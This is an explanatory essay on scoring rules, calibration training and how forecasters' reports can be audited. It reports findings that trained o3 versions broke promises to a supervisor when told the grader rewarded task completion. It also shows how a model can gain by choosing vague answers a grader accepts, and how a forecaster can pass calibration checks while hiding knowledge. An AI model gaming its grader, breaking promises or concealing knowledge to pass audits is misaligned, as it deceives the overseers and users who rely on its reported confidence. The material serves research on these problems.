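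In the simplest experiment, a model learned to predict events from 20 categories, each with its own fixed frequency, with the log score as its reward. With the division, it learned to report 1% for every category with a frequency below one half and 99% for every category above it, the most extreme reports available. Removing the division reduced its calibration error from 0.24 to 0.002.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's reports cluster around 70%. A small change in the report affects the log score 0.7/0.3 times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Rewards within the group therefore vary more when the event doesn't happen, and dividing by their spread shrinks them more, which weakens the penalty for overconfidence. Ye and colleagues derive a formula for where training then pulls the reports in large groups. In the new target, each outcome's probability is proportional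 to its true chance divided by the spread of its rewards. Here the proportions are 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for the event happening and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for it not happening, so the target is 0.49/0.58, or 84%. Once the reports cluster around 84%, the same calculation gives 93%, and further repetitions move the target towards certainty.

Turtel and colleagues saw this with real questions. Under standard GRPO, 39% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 8% fell in those ranges, but the model had other problems, such as switching between English and Chinese mid-sentence, so they added penalties for gibberish. Ye and colleagues found that the division worsened Brier scores but hardly changed how often the model's top answer was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem. Leaving out the division is now common in this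 kind of work.

### The probability of being marked correct

All of these rewards depend on whether an answer is correct, so training requires a way to check answers. For HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues required the answer to match the official one exactly, so a right answer in different words counted as wrong. In a math experiment, they kept only problems with numerical answers, because errors by the automatic checker could make training unstable. Chandak and colleagues had a small language model judge whether two answers meant the same thing, and estimated from manual checks that it was right at least 95% of the time.

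The best confidence to report is therefore the probability that the grader will accept the answer, just as the best forecast in the first section's example was the probability that the clerks would record the event. A model that writes its own answers can also choose one that the grader is likely to accept. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being true, and the grader would accept it only if it is true. A vaguer answer has a 50% chance of being true, but the grader would accept it whenever it is true and 40% of the time when it is false, so its chance of acceptance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%. The expected reward is 0.49 for the vaguer answer and 0.36 for the other, so the model does best to give the vaguer answer and claim 70% confidence in it, even though that answer is less likely to be true. A calibration check that used the same grader would not reveal the problem, because the grader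 would accept such answers 70% of the time.

Whether a model would deliberately look for such answers depends on what it has learned to aim for. A model that tries to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one that tries to please its grader, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these aims by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool in a coding task that they could finish only by using it.

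The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version's honesty depended much more than an early version's on what it had learned about the grader. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. In tests of programming style across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models also sided with the grader more often on average as training went on, although the trend was weak or uncertain on some sets. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training could make this kind of reward-seeking more common.

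Højmark's team did not test stated probabilities, and safety training might have changed the results. But if the tendency carried over to a model trained to state its confidence, the scoring rule would not discourage it, because the model would earn its best score by predicting the grader's verdict. It is also unclear what such a model would report in use, with no grader checking its answers. Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeker's behavior is then no longer tied to what its developers intend.

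### Scoring free text

Because it is unclear how to grade long forecasts, Chandak and colleagues did not train their model to write them. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in education, where students review one another's homework and an instructor's review serves as the truth. If a language model grades a student's review by simply comparing it with the instructor's, the student can sometimes expect a better grade for making up comments.

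Their method, which builds on earlier work by Wu and Jason Hartline, turns each review into a set of separate reports. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of a whole assignment and writes a rubric, a list of points such as whether the first step of a proof is correct. It then records whether a student's review agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't mention it. Not mentioning a point counts as reporting the prior, the share of all submissions for which the point was true. The grade is the average of the proper scores for each point in the rubric.

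If the first step was correct in 80% of submissions and the score is the Brier penalty, a student who has no idea about this submission expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying nothing, 0.20 for inventing praise and 0.80 for inventing a criticism, so silence is best. However, the method assumes students either know the answer or know nothing beyond the prior, and it gives them no way to say "probably". A student who is 95% sure the step is correct expects a penalty of 0.05 for claiming certainty and 0.07 for silence, so they do better by overstating their confidence.

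Lu and colleagues also adjust the scores so that the final grades come as close as possible to the instructor's. Their definition of "proper" allows ties, so an honest review is never worse than a dishonest one but may be no better.

Even if the language model puts the wrong points in the rubric, no policy has a higher expected score than honesty, provided the model reads the reviews correctly, because the score for each point is proper. But nothing outside the rubric affects the score. Suppose the city council from the earlier example asked an AI forecaster for a written assessment of the coming year, and scored it with a rubric that covered the earthquake and the strike but not the levee. The forecaster would get the same score whether its paragraph about the levee was honest, false or missing.

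## Laboratory tests of how strongly the rules reward honesty

A rubric leaves some statements unscored. Even on the scored ones, a forecaster may have little reason to be honest, because a dishonest report can have almost the same expected score as an honest one. Economists have tested how people respond to this weak incentive by telling them a probability, asking them to report it back, and paying them according to a proper rule.

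### Paying in chances to win

People paid by the Brier score tend to report probabilities closer to 50% than they should. Economists came to attribute this to risk aversion, which led the cautious forecaster in the first section to report 65% instead of 70%. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) cites a 1971 calculation in which a cautious forecaster who believes 90% does best to report about 64%. But Bickel found that under a common model of risk aversion, the shifts were usually small, and the log score was the least affected of the three rules.

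*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) proposed paying forecasters in chances to win a fixed prize. A cautious person may value a second $8 less than the first. But if the only possible results are $8 and nothing, even a cautious person should want the highest chance of $8. In the usual version of the rule, the chance of winning is 1 minus the Brier penalty.

Suppose someone hides either a red or a blue urn, and the forecaster knows there is an 80% chance that it is the red one.

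| Report for red | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Overall chance of $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The honest report gives the best chance of winning, but a report 10 percentage points above or below the honest one lowers that chance by only one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents.

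### What people did with the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, used this task at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, students saw the chance that the computer had picked the red urn and then stated how likely they thought that was, so the right answer was the number on the screen. (They also made two harder guesses in each round, after seeing balls drawn from the urn.) The students were all told that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 students each, differed in how much else they knew about the payment.

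| What the students knew about the payment | False reports, all rounds | When the true chance was 50% | When it was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| A description in words, without the chances | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

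Only 15% of the students with full information were honest in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who knew only that accuracy was best. The false reports were off by 17 percentage points on average. With full information, they also leaned toward 50%. When the true chance was not 50%, 28% of reports were too close to 50% and 17% were too close to the nearer extreme. This lean disappeared among students who knew only that accuracy was best.

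A fifth group saw no numbers at first, but after each round they learned what chance of winning their reports had given them. Their rate of false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

The first table shows the likely reason. A student who lowers a report from 80% to 70% reduces the chance of winning by 5 points if the urn is red, but raises it by 15 points if the urn is blue. The gain is tempting to anyone who doesn't weight it by the 20% chance of blue. Some students said afterwards that they had stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize either way. Risk aversion does not explain the pull toward 50%, because the binarized rule accounts for it and the students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict their false reports. The calculator weighted the gains and losses for them and removed the pull, but many still reported falsely.

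To check whether the wording of the belief question caused the false reports, Danz and colleagues offered 162 people the pairs of chances without asking about beliefs. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance. When red had a 20% chance, half of them chose a more evenly balanced pair. Paying by the ordinary Brier score gave similar results to the binarized rule, with 39.2% of reports false when people had full information about the payment and 25.6% when they did not.

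This distortion can change researchers' conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated Muriel Niederle and Vesterlund's well-known 2007 study of why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants saw no numbers, men put their chance of winning 15 percentage points higher than equally able women did, and this greater confidence helped explain why men entered more often. When participants saw the numbers, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant, and confidence seemed to explain none of the difference in entry.

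### How far the results carry over

In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage people from reporting truthfully. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the bias toward the center, but it reanalyzed the original data and did not test new participants.

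Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, found much less misreporting. Under the binarized rule with the chances shown, 97% of individuals correctly reported a 60% chance and 85% a 50% chance. Participants also worked in pairs so that the researchers could read their chats for signs of manipulation, which appeared in 18 of 61 pairs, counting those who only experimented with the payment calculator. When Healy and Kagel tried the Pittsburgh task online, the results depended on the screen design. They suspect that Pittsburgh's clickable slider and small print encouraged errors. However, their easiest questions had answers of 50% and 60%, and the Pittsburgh students made most of their false reports further from the center.

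Healy and Kagel also tried a rule that is not proper, the linear rule from the first section, under which the best report is always 0% or 100%. With a true chance of 60%, reporting 100% raises the chance of winning from 52% to 60%. Yet 90% of individuals reported 60%. They gave up eight percentage points of their chance to win, far more than a 20-point lie loses under the binarized rule. Healy and Kagel suggest that people dislike lying, which makes the rules look more effective than they are. An AI forecaster might not share that dislike.

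Healy and Kagel prefer a price list. Each row offers a choice between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated chance, such as 40%, and the forecaster names the row where they would switch from the first option to the second. The computer picks a row at random and pays according to the forecaster's choice on that row. A false report gives the forecaster the worse option on some rows, which is easier to see than the best balance between the two changing chances in the binarized rule. By a similar calculation to the earlier one, the expected loss from a false report is only half that under the binarized rule, but people were about as honest with the list.

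Asking people for their beliefs without paying for accuracy may work as well. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* that the binarized rule and another theoretically sound method demanded more mental effort than unpaid questions. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of that study, reports that the binarized rule did badly even with people who were good with numbers.

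An AI forecaster may not make the same mistakes as people. But small lies are cheap because of the algebra, whoever tells them.

### The flat region

If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.50, reporting 0.52 adds only 0.02², or 0.0004, to its expected Brier penalty. The flat region is the range of reports around the honest one whose expected scores are almost as good. It extends 1 percentage point on each side of the honest report if we allow an added penalty of up to 0.0001, and 10 points if we allow 0.01. Training that stops slightly short of the best score can leave a forecaster anywhere in this region.

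Other smooth rules have flat regions too. In the first section's picture, the loss from a false report is the gap between the curve G and a tangent. Near the point of contact this gap is approximately

½ G″(p)(r − p)²,

where G″, the sharpness of the curve's bend, is 2 for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score. Under the log score, reporting 0.52 instead of 0.50 therefore costs about 0.0008.

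The temptation to hedge also remains. In *ExpEcon Methods*, his slides for a graduate course, Healy points out that every smooth proper rule must offer the trade-off that seems to have misled the Pittsburgh students. If a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely, honesty is best only if a tiny move toward 50% gains four times as much when the event doesn't happen as it loses when it does, because the event is four times as likely to happen as not. At 99%, the gain must be 99 times the loss.

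### What a small outside interest buys

The first section showed that under the Brier score, a forecaster that gains b for each unit of reported probability does best to report p + b/2. This lie lowers its expected score by b²/4 but gains it b²/2 from its outside interest, so it always gains on balance. With b = 0.04 and p = 0.5, the forecaster reports 52%, losing 0.0004 in expected score and gaining 0.0008 from its outside interest. This interest is weak, since even moving the report from 0 to 1 would add only 0.04, a twenty-fifth of the difference between the best and worst possible Brier scores.

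Under the log score, the same interest moves the report by about b × p(1 − p), which changes a report of 50% to 51%. The two scores differ more for rare events. With this interest, a forecaster that believes the probability is 1% would report 3% under the Brier score and 1.04% under the log score.

Many outside interests depend on a decision, so the forecaster gains only if its report crosses a threshold. Suppose a city will evacuate a district if the forecast reaches 50%, and the forecaster values an evacuation at V. If it believes the probability is p, below 50%, then reporting 50% lowers its expected score by (0.5 − p)², so it will lie if p is within √V of the threshold. With V = 0.01, it will report 50% if it believes 41%, but will report honestly if it believes 30%.

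In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2013) studied, in theory and by experiment, how outside interests affect the beliefs people report. Some participants had a financial stake in the event they were predicting, and some could hedge their forecast with another bet. Armantier and Treich found complex distortions in the reports and doubted that proper rules could recover true beliefs in general economic settings.

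### How many questions an auditor needs

An auditor who cannot see the forecaster's beliefs can compare its reports with what happens. Suppose the forecaster says 52% for each of a long series of independent events whose true probability is 50%. The share of events that happen will vary by chance around 50%, with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n after n events.

Auditors commonly accept a 5% risk of accusing an honest forecaster and want an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one. For this, the shift has to be about 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 for the first requirement and 0.84 for the second), so

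n ≈ (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.02)² = 4,900.

| Steady shift near 50% | Cost to the forecaster per question (Brier) | Outside interest b that makes it worthwhile | Questions needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 19,600 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 4,900 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.10 | 780 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.20 | 190 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many questions. Metaculus's bot tournaments would take more than three years to reach 4,900 questions, even if every question had a probability near 50%. Rare events require fewer questions because their outcomes vary less. About 1,200 are enough to detect a forecaster that says 7% when the true probability is 5%.

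Comparing only scores is less efficient. If an honest forecaster and the shifted one answer the same questions, the gap between their Brier penalties averages 0.0004 but has a standard deviation of 0.02, so it takes about 19,600 questions to show that the honest one scores better.

These figures assume the auditor knows which questions to group together. If the forecaster raises some reports by 0.02 and lowers as many others, the average looks right, and the auditor must first guess the grouping. A forecaster that shifts only its reports on levees might never answer 4,900 questions about levees. An AI forecaster can easily answer thousands of test questions, but the test would help only if the forecaster shifted those answers in the same way.

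### Paying an interested expert

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012), Boutilier asked what a decision-maker can do about an expert with a stake in the decision. In his example, a company's strategy chief asks the head of a division how likely a new product is to sell well. The company will develop the product if the probability is high enough, and developing it would give the division head more influence.

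Boutilier's remedy is for the company to choose a strictly proper score, work out what the decision is worth to her, and pay her the score minus that amount. Her pay and her benefit from the decision then add up to the proper score, so she again does best by reporting honestly. Boutilier proved that every compensation rule that makes honesty her only best report has this form.

Suppose that the company will go ahead if she says 50% or more, that she is paid by the Brier score, and that going ahead is worth 0.05 to her in the same units. She will then say 50% whenever her real probability is between about 28% and 50%. If the company subtracts 0.05 from her score when it goes ahead, she no longer has a reason to do this.

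The company must know the figure of 0.05. If it guesses 0.04, she still gains 0.01 from a launch and will exaggerate whenever she believes the chance is 40% or more. Offsetting 80% of her gain therefore removes only slightly more than half of the range in which she lies. More generally, Boutilier shows that if the decision-maker knows each of the expert's benefits to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying, or δ if the decision-maker uses the same point in each range, such as the middle. Under the Brier score, her report on a yes/no question can then be off by at most √(2δ) in the first case and √δ in the second. To guarantee a report within 0.02 of the truth, the decision-maker would have to know her benefits to within 0.0004 even in the second case.

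The company's losses are limited too. Suppose the product would earn $10 million if it sold well and lose $10 million if it didn't. At a 50% chance of success, the company would break even on average, so lies about probabilities just below 50% do little harm. A division head who believes 49% and says 50% costs the company $200,000 on average, while one who believes 40% and says 50% costs it $2 million. With no compensation, the worst case would be about $4.5 million.

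The expert does not need to know the company's threshold, because the company can announce the score and promise to subtract from it whatever benefit she gets from the decision. Without that subtraction, keeping the threshold secret weakens her incentive to lie but doesn't remove it. Getting her to take part can be expensive, though. If she expects the company to choose her favorite option without a forecast, she will agree to give one only if her pay and benefit together are worth at least as much to her as that option. Boutilier therefore recommends experts who have little at stake in the decision or whose interests are close to the decision-maker's.

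He argues that companies usually have a rough idea of what their managers want. The developers of an AI forecaster may have no idea what it wants, and to use this remedy they would need to express its interest in each decision in units of its score.

### Rewarding precision

The bend in the curve also determines how much a forecaster gains from research. Suppose a forecaster gives a coin a 50% chance of heads, but could find out whether the true chance is 48% or 52%. It expects the research to lower its Brier penalty by 0.0004, which may not be worth the effort. Lying by 0.02 would raise its expected penalty by the same amount.

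Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, turned this into a way of comparing rules. A forecaster has to predict tomorrow's toss of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Today it can toss the coin as often as it likes, at a cost of c per toss. After n tosses, one more is worth about p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2n²), so the forecaster stops when this falls below c. For small c, the average error in its final report is approximately 0.95 × c^(1/4) times the rule's incentivization index:

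∫₀¹ (x(1 − x) / G″(x))^(1/4) dx.

A lower index is better. Multiplying any rule by ten would lower its index, so Neyman and colleagues first put the rules on the same scale. On that scale, a forecaster who makes no tosses and says 50% scores 0, and one who always knows the exact bias scores 1 on average.

| Rule | Index | Average error if a toss costs 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.253 | 0.0240 |
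| Log | 0.260 | 0.0247 |
| Brier (quadratic) | 0.279 | 0.0265 |
| Spherical | 0.296 | 0.0281 |

The spherical rule divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities. The log score comes within 3% of the best possible rule. But the best rule depends on which errors matter. The Brier score does better than the log score if the aim is mainly to avoid very large errors.

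The choice of rule matters less here than the size of the payments. Doubling the payments reduces the average error by 16%, as does halving the cost of a toss, while switching from the Brier score to the best possible rule reduces it by 9%. But larger payments also have diminishing returns. The average error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the payments, so halving it requires payments 16 times as large.

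### Larger stakes and steeper rules

Larger stakes also reduce lying when the forecaster has a fixed outside interest. If the Brier score is multiplied by s, the forecaster's best report is p + b/(2s), so doubling the stakes halves the lie. If the forecaster instead gains from a report that crosses a threshold, the stakes must be four times as large to halve the range of beliefs in which the forecaster lies. In the Pittsburgh task, a prize of $100 would make a lie of 10 points cost $1, but a lie of 2 points would cost only 4 cents.

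Multiplying an AI forecaster's training rewards by a constant may have no effect. The standard version of GRPO, the training algorithm described in the previous section, divides the rewards by their spread, which cancels the multiplication.

Larger stakes can also increase the distortion caused by risk aversion. Suppose a forecaster paid in money believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the value it places on each extra dollar falls at a constant percentage rate as the payment grows. If it reports 69% when the payments are small, it will report 64% when they are ten times as large and 54% when they are a hundred times as large. Armantier and Treich included larger payments among the causes of distortion they studied. The binarized rule avoids this problem for anyone who maximizes the chance of winning, but the Pittsburgh students often did not.

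Experimenters can reduce false reports by telling people that honesty pays best without showing them the payoff numbers. This option is not available for an AI forecaster trained on its scores, because training exposes it to the incentives.

The remaining option is a rule whose curve G bends more sharply. But if payments must stay between 0 and 1, the slope of G must stay between −1 and 1, so the total bend (G″ added up over all probabilities from 0 to 1) cannot exceed 2. The Brier score reaches this limit and spreads the bend evenly. Healy concludes that any other rule with the same payment limits must give a weaker incentive for honesty at some probability.

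For example, a rule could have G″ = 11 between 45% and 55% and G″ = 1 everywhere else. A lie of 0.02 near 50% would lower the expected score by 0.0022, compared with 0.0004 under the Brier score, but the same lie near 20% would lower it by only 0.0002. The log score's G can curve sharply near 0 and 1 only because its penalties are unlimited. If forecasters may report only from 1% to 99%, and payments are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the log score's G″ is about 22 at 1% but only 0.87 at 50%, less than half the Brier score's.

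This trade-off is worth making if only one decision matters. Boutilier notes that lies can hurt the decision-maker only by changing the decision, so the rule needs to penalize them strongly only near the probabilities where the decision changes. Danz and colleagues likewise suggest asking people coarser questions with starker incentives, such as whether a probability is above 30%.

Taken to its limit, this idea leads back to the zero-one score, which puts the whole bend at 50%. If a city evacuates at 50%, a forecaster that believes 48% but reports 50% loses 0.04 under the zero-one score, a hundred times as much as under the Brier score. But under the zero-one score, the forecaster can report any probability on the same side of 50% as its belief without losing anything.

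Averaging the two scores gives a strictly proper rule. The expected penalty for the same lie is then about 0.02, and a forecaster that values an evacuation at 0.01 will exaggerate only if it believes the probability is at least 49%, compared with 40% under the Brier score. The penalty for lies that do not cross the threshold is half what it is under the Brier score. The averaged rule would suit a city that only needs to decide about an evacuation, but not a hospital that uses the same forecast and starts preparing at 20%.

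## A forecaster that passes calibration checks without knowledge

An auditor cannot see what a forecaster believes, so the usual check compares the forecaster's reports with what happened. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes the standard version. The auditor takes all the days on which a weather forecaster said 30% and finds the share on which it rained. The forecaster is well calibrated if that share is 30% and every other probability the forecaster used also matches how often it rained after that forecast.

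The check catches real failings. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that optimistic pundits gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true only 15% of the time. But a forecaster can pass the check while knowing nothing about the weather or hiding most of what it knows.

### Two calibrated forecasters

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25.

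The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts in 1973, which shows where the difference comes from. Sort N days into groups by forecast. In group k, the forecast is f_k on n_k days, and it rains on a share o_k of them. If it rains on a share o of all days, the average Brier score is

(1/N) Σ n_k(f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term is the calibration error. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, and it lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the weather.

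| Forecasts when it rains every other day | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on wet days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 75% on wet days, 25% on dry days | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster in the middle row fails the calibration check but is far more useful than the one in the bottom row. Anyone who kept a record of its forecasts would soon learn to read 75% as 100%. Foster and Hart proved that replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same forecast lowers the Brier score, in the long run, by at least the calibration error. This holds for any forecaster and any weather. The correction can't help the forecaster who says 50% every day, because its forecasts don't distinguish one day from another.

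Sharpness is how close the reports are to 0% or 100%. It depends only on the reports, so a forecaster can be sharp without knowing anything, just by reporting extreme probabilities. If a forecaster is calibrated, though, each f_k equals o_k, and more spread-out reports mean higher resolution.

Calibration has some value for people who act on forecasts. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that users of a calibrated forecaster could not have done better by consistently responding differently to a particular probability. But hearing a 50% chance of rain every day doesn't help someone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

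They also show that a forecaster who is calibrated under the Brier score is calibrated under every other bounded proper score. The same is not true of resolution, so two rules can give opposite rankings of how much two calibrated forecasters know. For example, suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster says 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest. Another is certain and correct on 32% of days and says 50% on the rest. The first has the better Brier score (0.160 against 0.170), but the second has the better expected log score (−0.471 against −0.500).

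### Calibrated whatever the weather

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of wet and dry days by choosing its forecasts partly at random. It doesn't even need to know how often it rains, which a forecaster who says 50% every day must know to be calibrated.

This would be impossible without the random choice. Dawid had proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must be certain, by those same probabilities, that it will turn out to be calibrated. He thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some forecaster could actually be calibrated on every sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no forecaster following a fixed rule can be. Such a forecaster's next forecast is predictable, so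 there could be weather in which the chance of rain is 80% whenever the forecast is 30%, and 20% whenever it is 70%. This weather is contrived, but a guarantee of calibration on every sequence has to cover it.

Foster and Vohra treat the problem as a game between the forecaster and an opponent called Nature. Nature picks a sequence of wet and dry days, the forecaster picks a forecasting rule, and the forecaster's loss is its calibration error. Both may choose at random. If Nature has to move first and announce the probabilities it will use to pick the sequence, the forecaster can calculate the true chance of rain each day and report it to the nearest whole percentage. Over a long run its calibration error will be small because its forecasts are correct.

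By the minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, neither side in a finite game like this one gains from moving second, as long as both can randomize. So if the forecaster can keep its expected error small when Nature moves first, it can also do so when it moves first, using a randomized method that works against every sequence. The proof in Foster and Vohra's survey gives an expected calibration error of at most 0.01 for forecasts in whole percentages, but only over a run of well over a million days.

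The minimax argument shows only that such a method exists, but Foster and Hart note that some of the known methods are extremely simple. One of them keeps a balance for each possible forecast, equal to the number of rainy days on which it gave that forecast minus the number the forecast implied. Suppose it forecasts in steps of 10 percentage points. If it has said 60% on ten days and it rained on eight of them, the balance for 60% is +2. If it has said 70% on ten days and it rained on six, the balance for 70% is −1.

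The balance for 0% can never be negative, and the balance for 100% can never be positive. So either some forecast has a balance of zero, and the method uses it, or there are two neighboring forecasts like these, where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. In the second case, the method picks one of the two at random, each with a probability proportional to the size of the other's balance. Here it forecasts 60% with probability 1/3 and 70% with probability 2/3.

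To see why this works, add up the squares of all the balances. Apart from a small amount that never exceeds 1 per day, the expected change in this total is

1/3 × 2 × 2 × 0.4 − 2/3 × 2 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.13 if it rains, and

−1/3 × 2 × 2 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 2 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.13 if it doesn't.

The two figures are the same, so no choice of weather can make the total grow faster. The balances therefore stay small compared with the number of days, and the frequencies of rain end up close to the forecasts. With forecasts in steps of 1 point, both figures would be a tenth as large.

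The method requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast, so it would not help a forecaster that had to answer a list of questions at once. It also fails if the outcome can depend on the day's random choice. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) points out that someone who controls an event and sees the forecast first can make the event happen when the forecast is below 50% and prevent it otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

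These forecasts have almost no calibration error, so by Murphy's formula their Brier score is roughly uncertainty minus resolution. That is never much worse than the score of someone who knew the overall frequency of rain from the start. If the weather had a pattern, a forecaster who understood it would get a better Brier score. Foster and Hart conclude that calibration alone is the wrong test of expertise.

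### Harder tests

An auditor could look for patterns the forecaster has missed. Foster and Vohra describe weather that repeats two dry days followed by two wet ones. A forecast of a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated over all days, and also over the odd days and the even days separately. But it rains on every day that follows two dry ones, so an auditor who checks only those days will find that 50% was wrong.

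Dawid considered forecasters who misreport their probabilities to look better calibrated, and observed that this would not guarantee success on every such selection of days. However, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a forecaster without knowledge can pass an infinite list of these checks at once, including those for every selection rule a computer program could carry out.

Alvaro Sandroni obtained a more general result in the same year. It covers any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and gives a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. A forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also pass with a probability of at least 95%, on every sequence. The proof uses the same game. If Nature announced its probabilities first, the forecaster could report them and pass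 with at least that probability, so by the minimax theorem it can do as well without the announcement. A one-day test makes this less surprising. Either outcome is consistent with almost any forecast, so a test that rarely fails honest experts has to pass nearly everyone. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, since the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from a set of known ones.

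*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extends the result to tests with no deadline, provided they depend only on the forecasts made and the outcomes so far. The paper illustrates the problem using a weak test that compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster can pass by saying 50% on the first day, then 100% whenever its forecasts have been too low on average and 0% whenever they have been too high. This keeps the sum of its forecasts within a half of the number of rainy days. Shmaya extended the result to practically every test of this kind that a mathematician could write down.

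One way around these theorems is to ask for the forecaster's whole theory in advance, including what it would predict after every possible run of weather. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed such a test. It rarely rejects a true theory, and a forecaster cannot be sure of passing it by choosing theories at random. In practice, the test could take an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster, and people rarely have a complete theory to hand over. An AI forecaster's theory is easier to examine because its developers can run copies of it on invented histories and see what it predicts, although they could try only a tiny fraction of them.

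Limits on computing power offer another way to catch a forecaster without knowledge. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra designed a quick test that treats the outcomes as a large number followed by its factors. To be sure of passing without knowledge, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers, for which there is no publicly known fast method on ordinary computers. The general theorems still show that an ignorant forecaster can pass. But doing so may take far more computation than running the test, whereas a few lines of code are enough to pass the ordinary calibration check.

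The theorems also assume an evaluator who knows nothing about the process. Real evaluators usually know something, for example that Denver's weather this week is much like its weather in the same week of other years, so they can reject forecasts that make no sense.

### Holding back what one knows

A forecaster can also hide what it knows and stay calibrated, because calibration doesn't measure resolution. Suppose a court asks an AI forecaster for the probability that each of 100 defendants is guilty, and the forecaster knows exactly which 30 are. It reports 50% for those 30 and for 30 of the innocent defendants, and 0% for the other 40. Half of the defendants it gave 50% are guilty and none of those it gave 0% are, so it is perfectly calibrated.

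| Reports | Defendants given 50% or more | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the guilty, 0% for the innocent | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% for the guilty and 30 innocent defendants, 0% for the rest | 60 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 30% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

The numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion*, a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In their example, a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible chooses how to investigate but must report the result truthfully. If the investigation is thorough, the judge convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. If it instead clears 40% of defendants and leaves the judge 50% sure that each of the others is guilty, the judge convicts 60%. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and interprets the result correctly.

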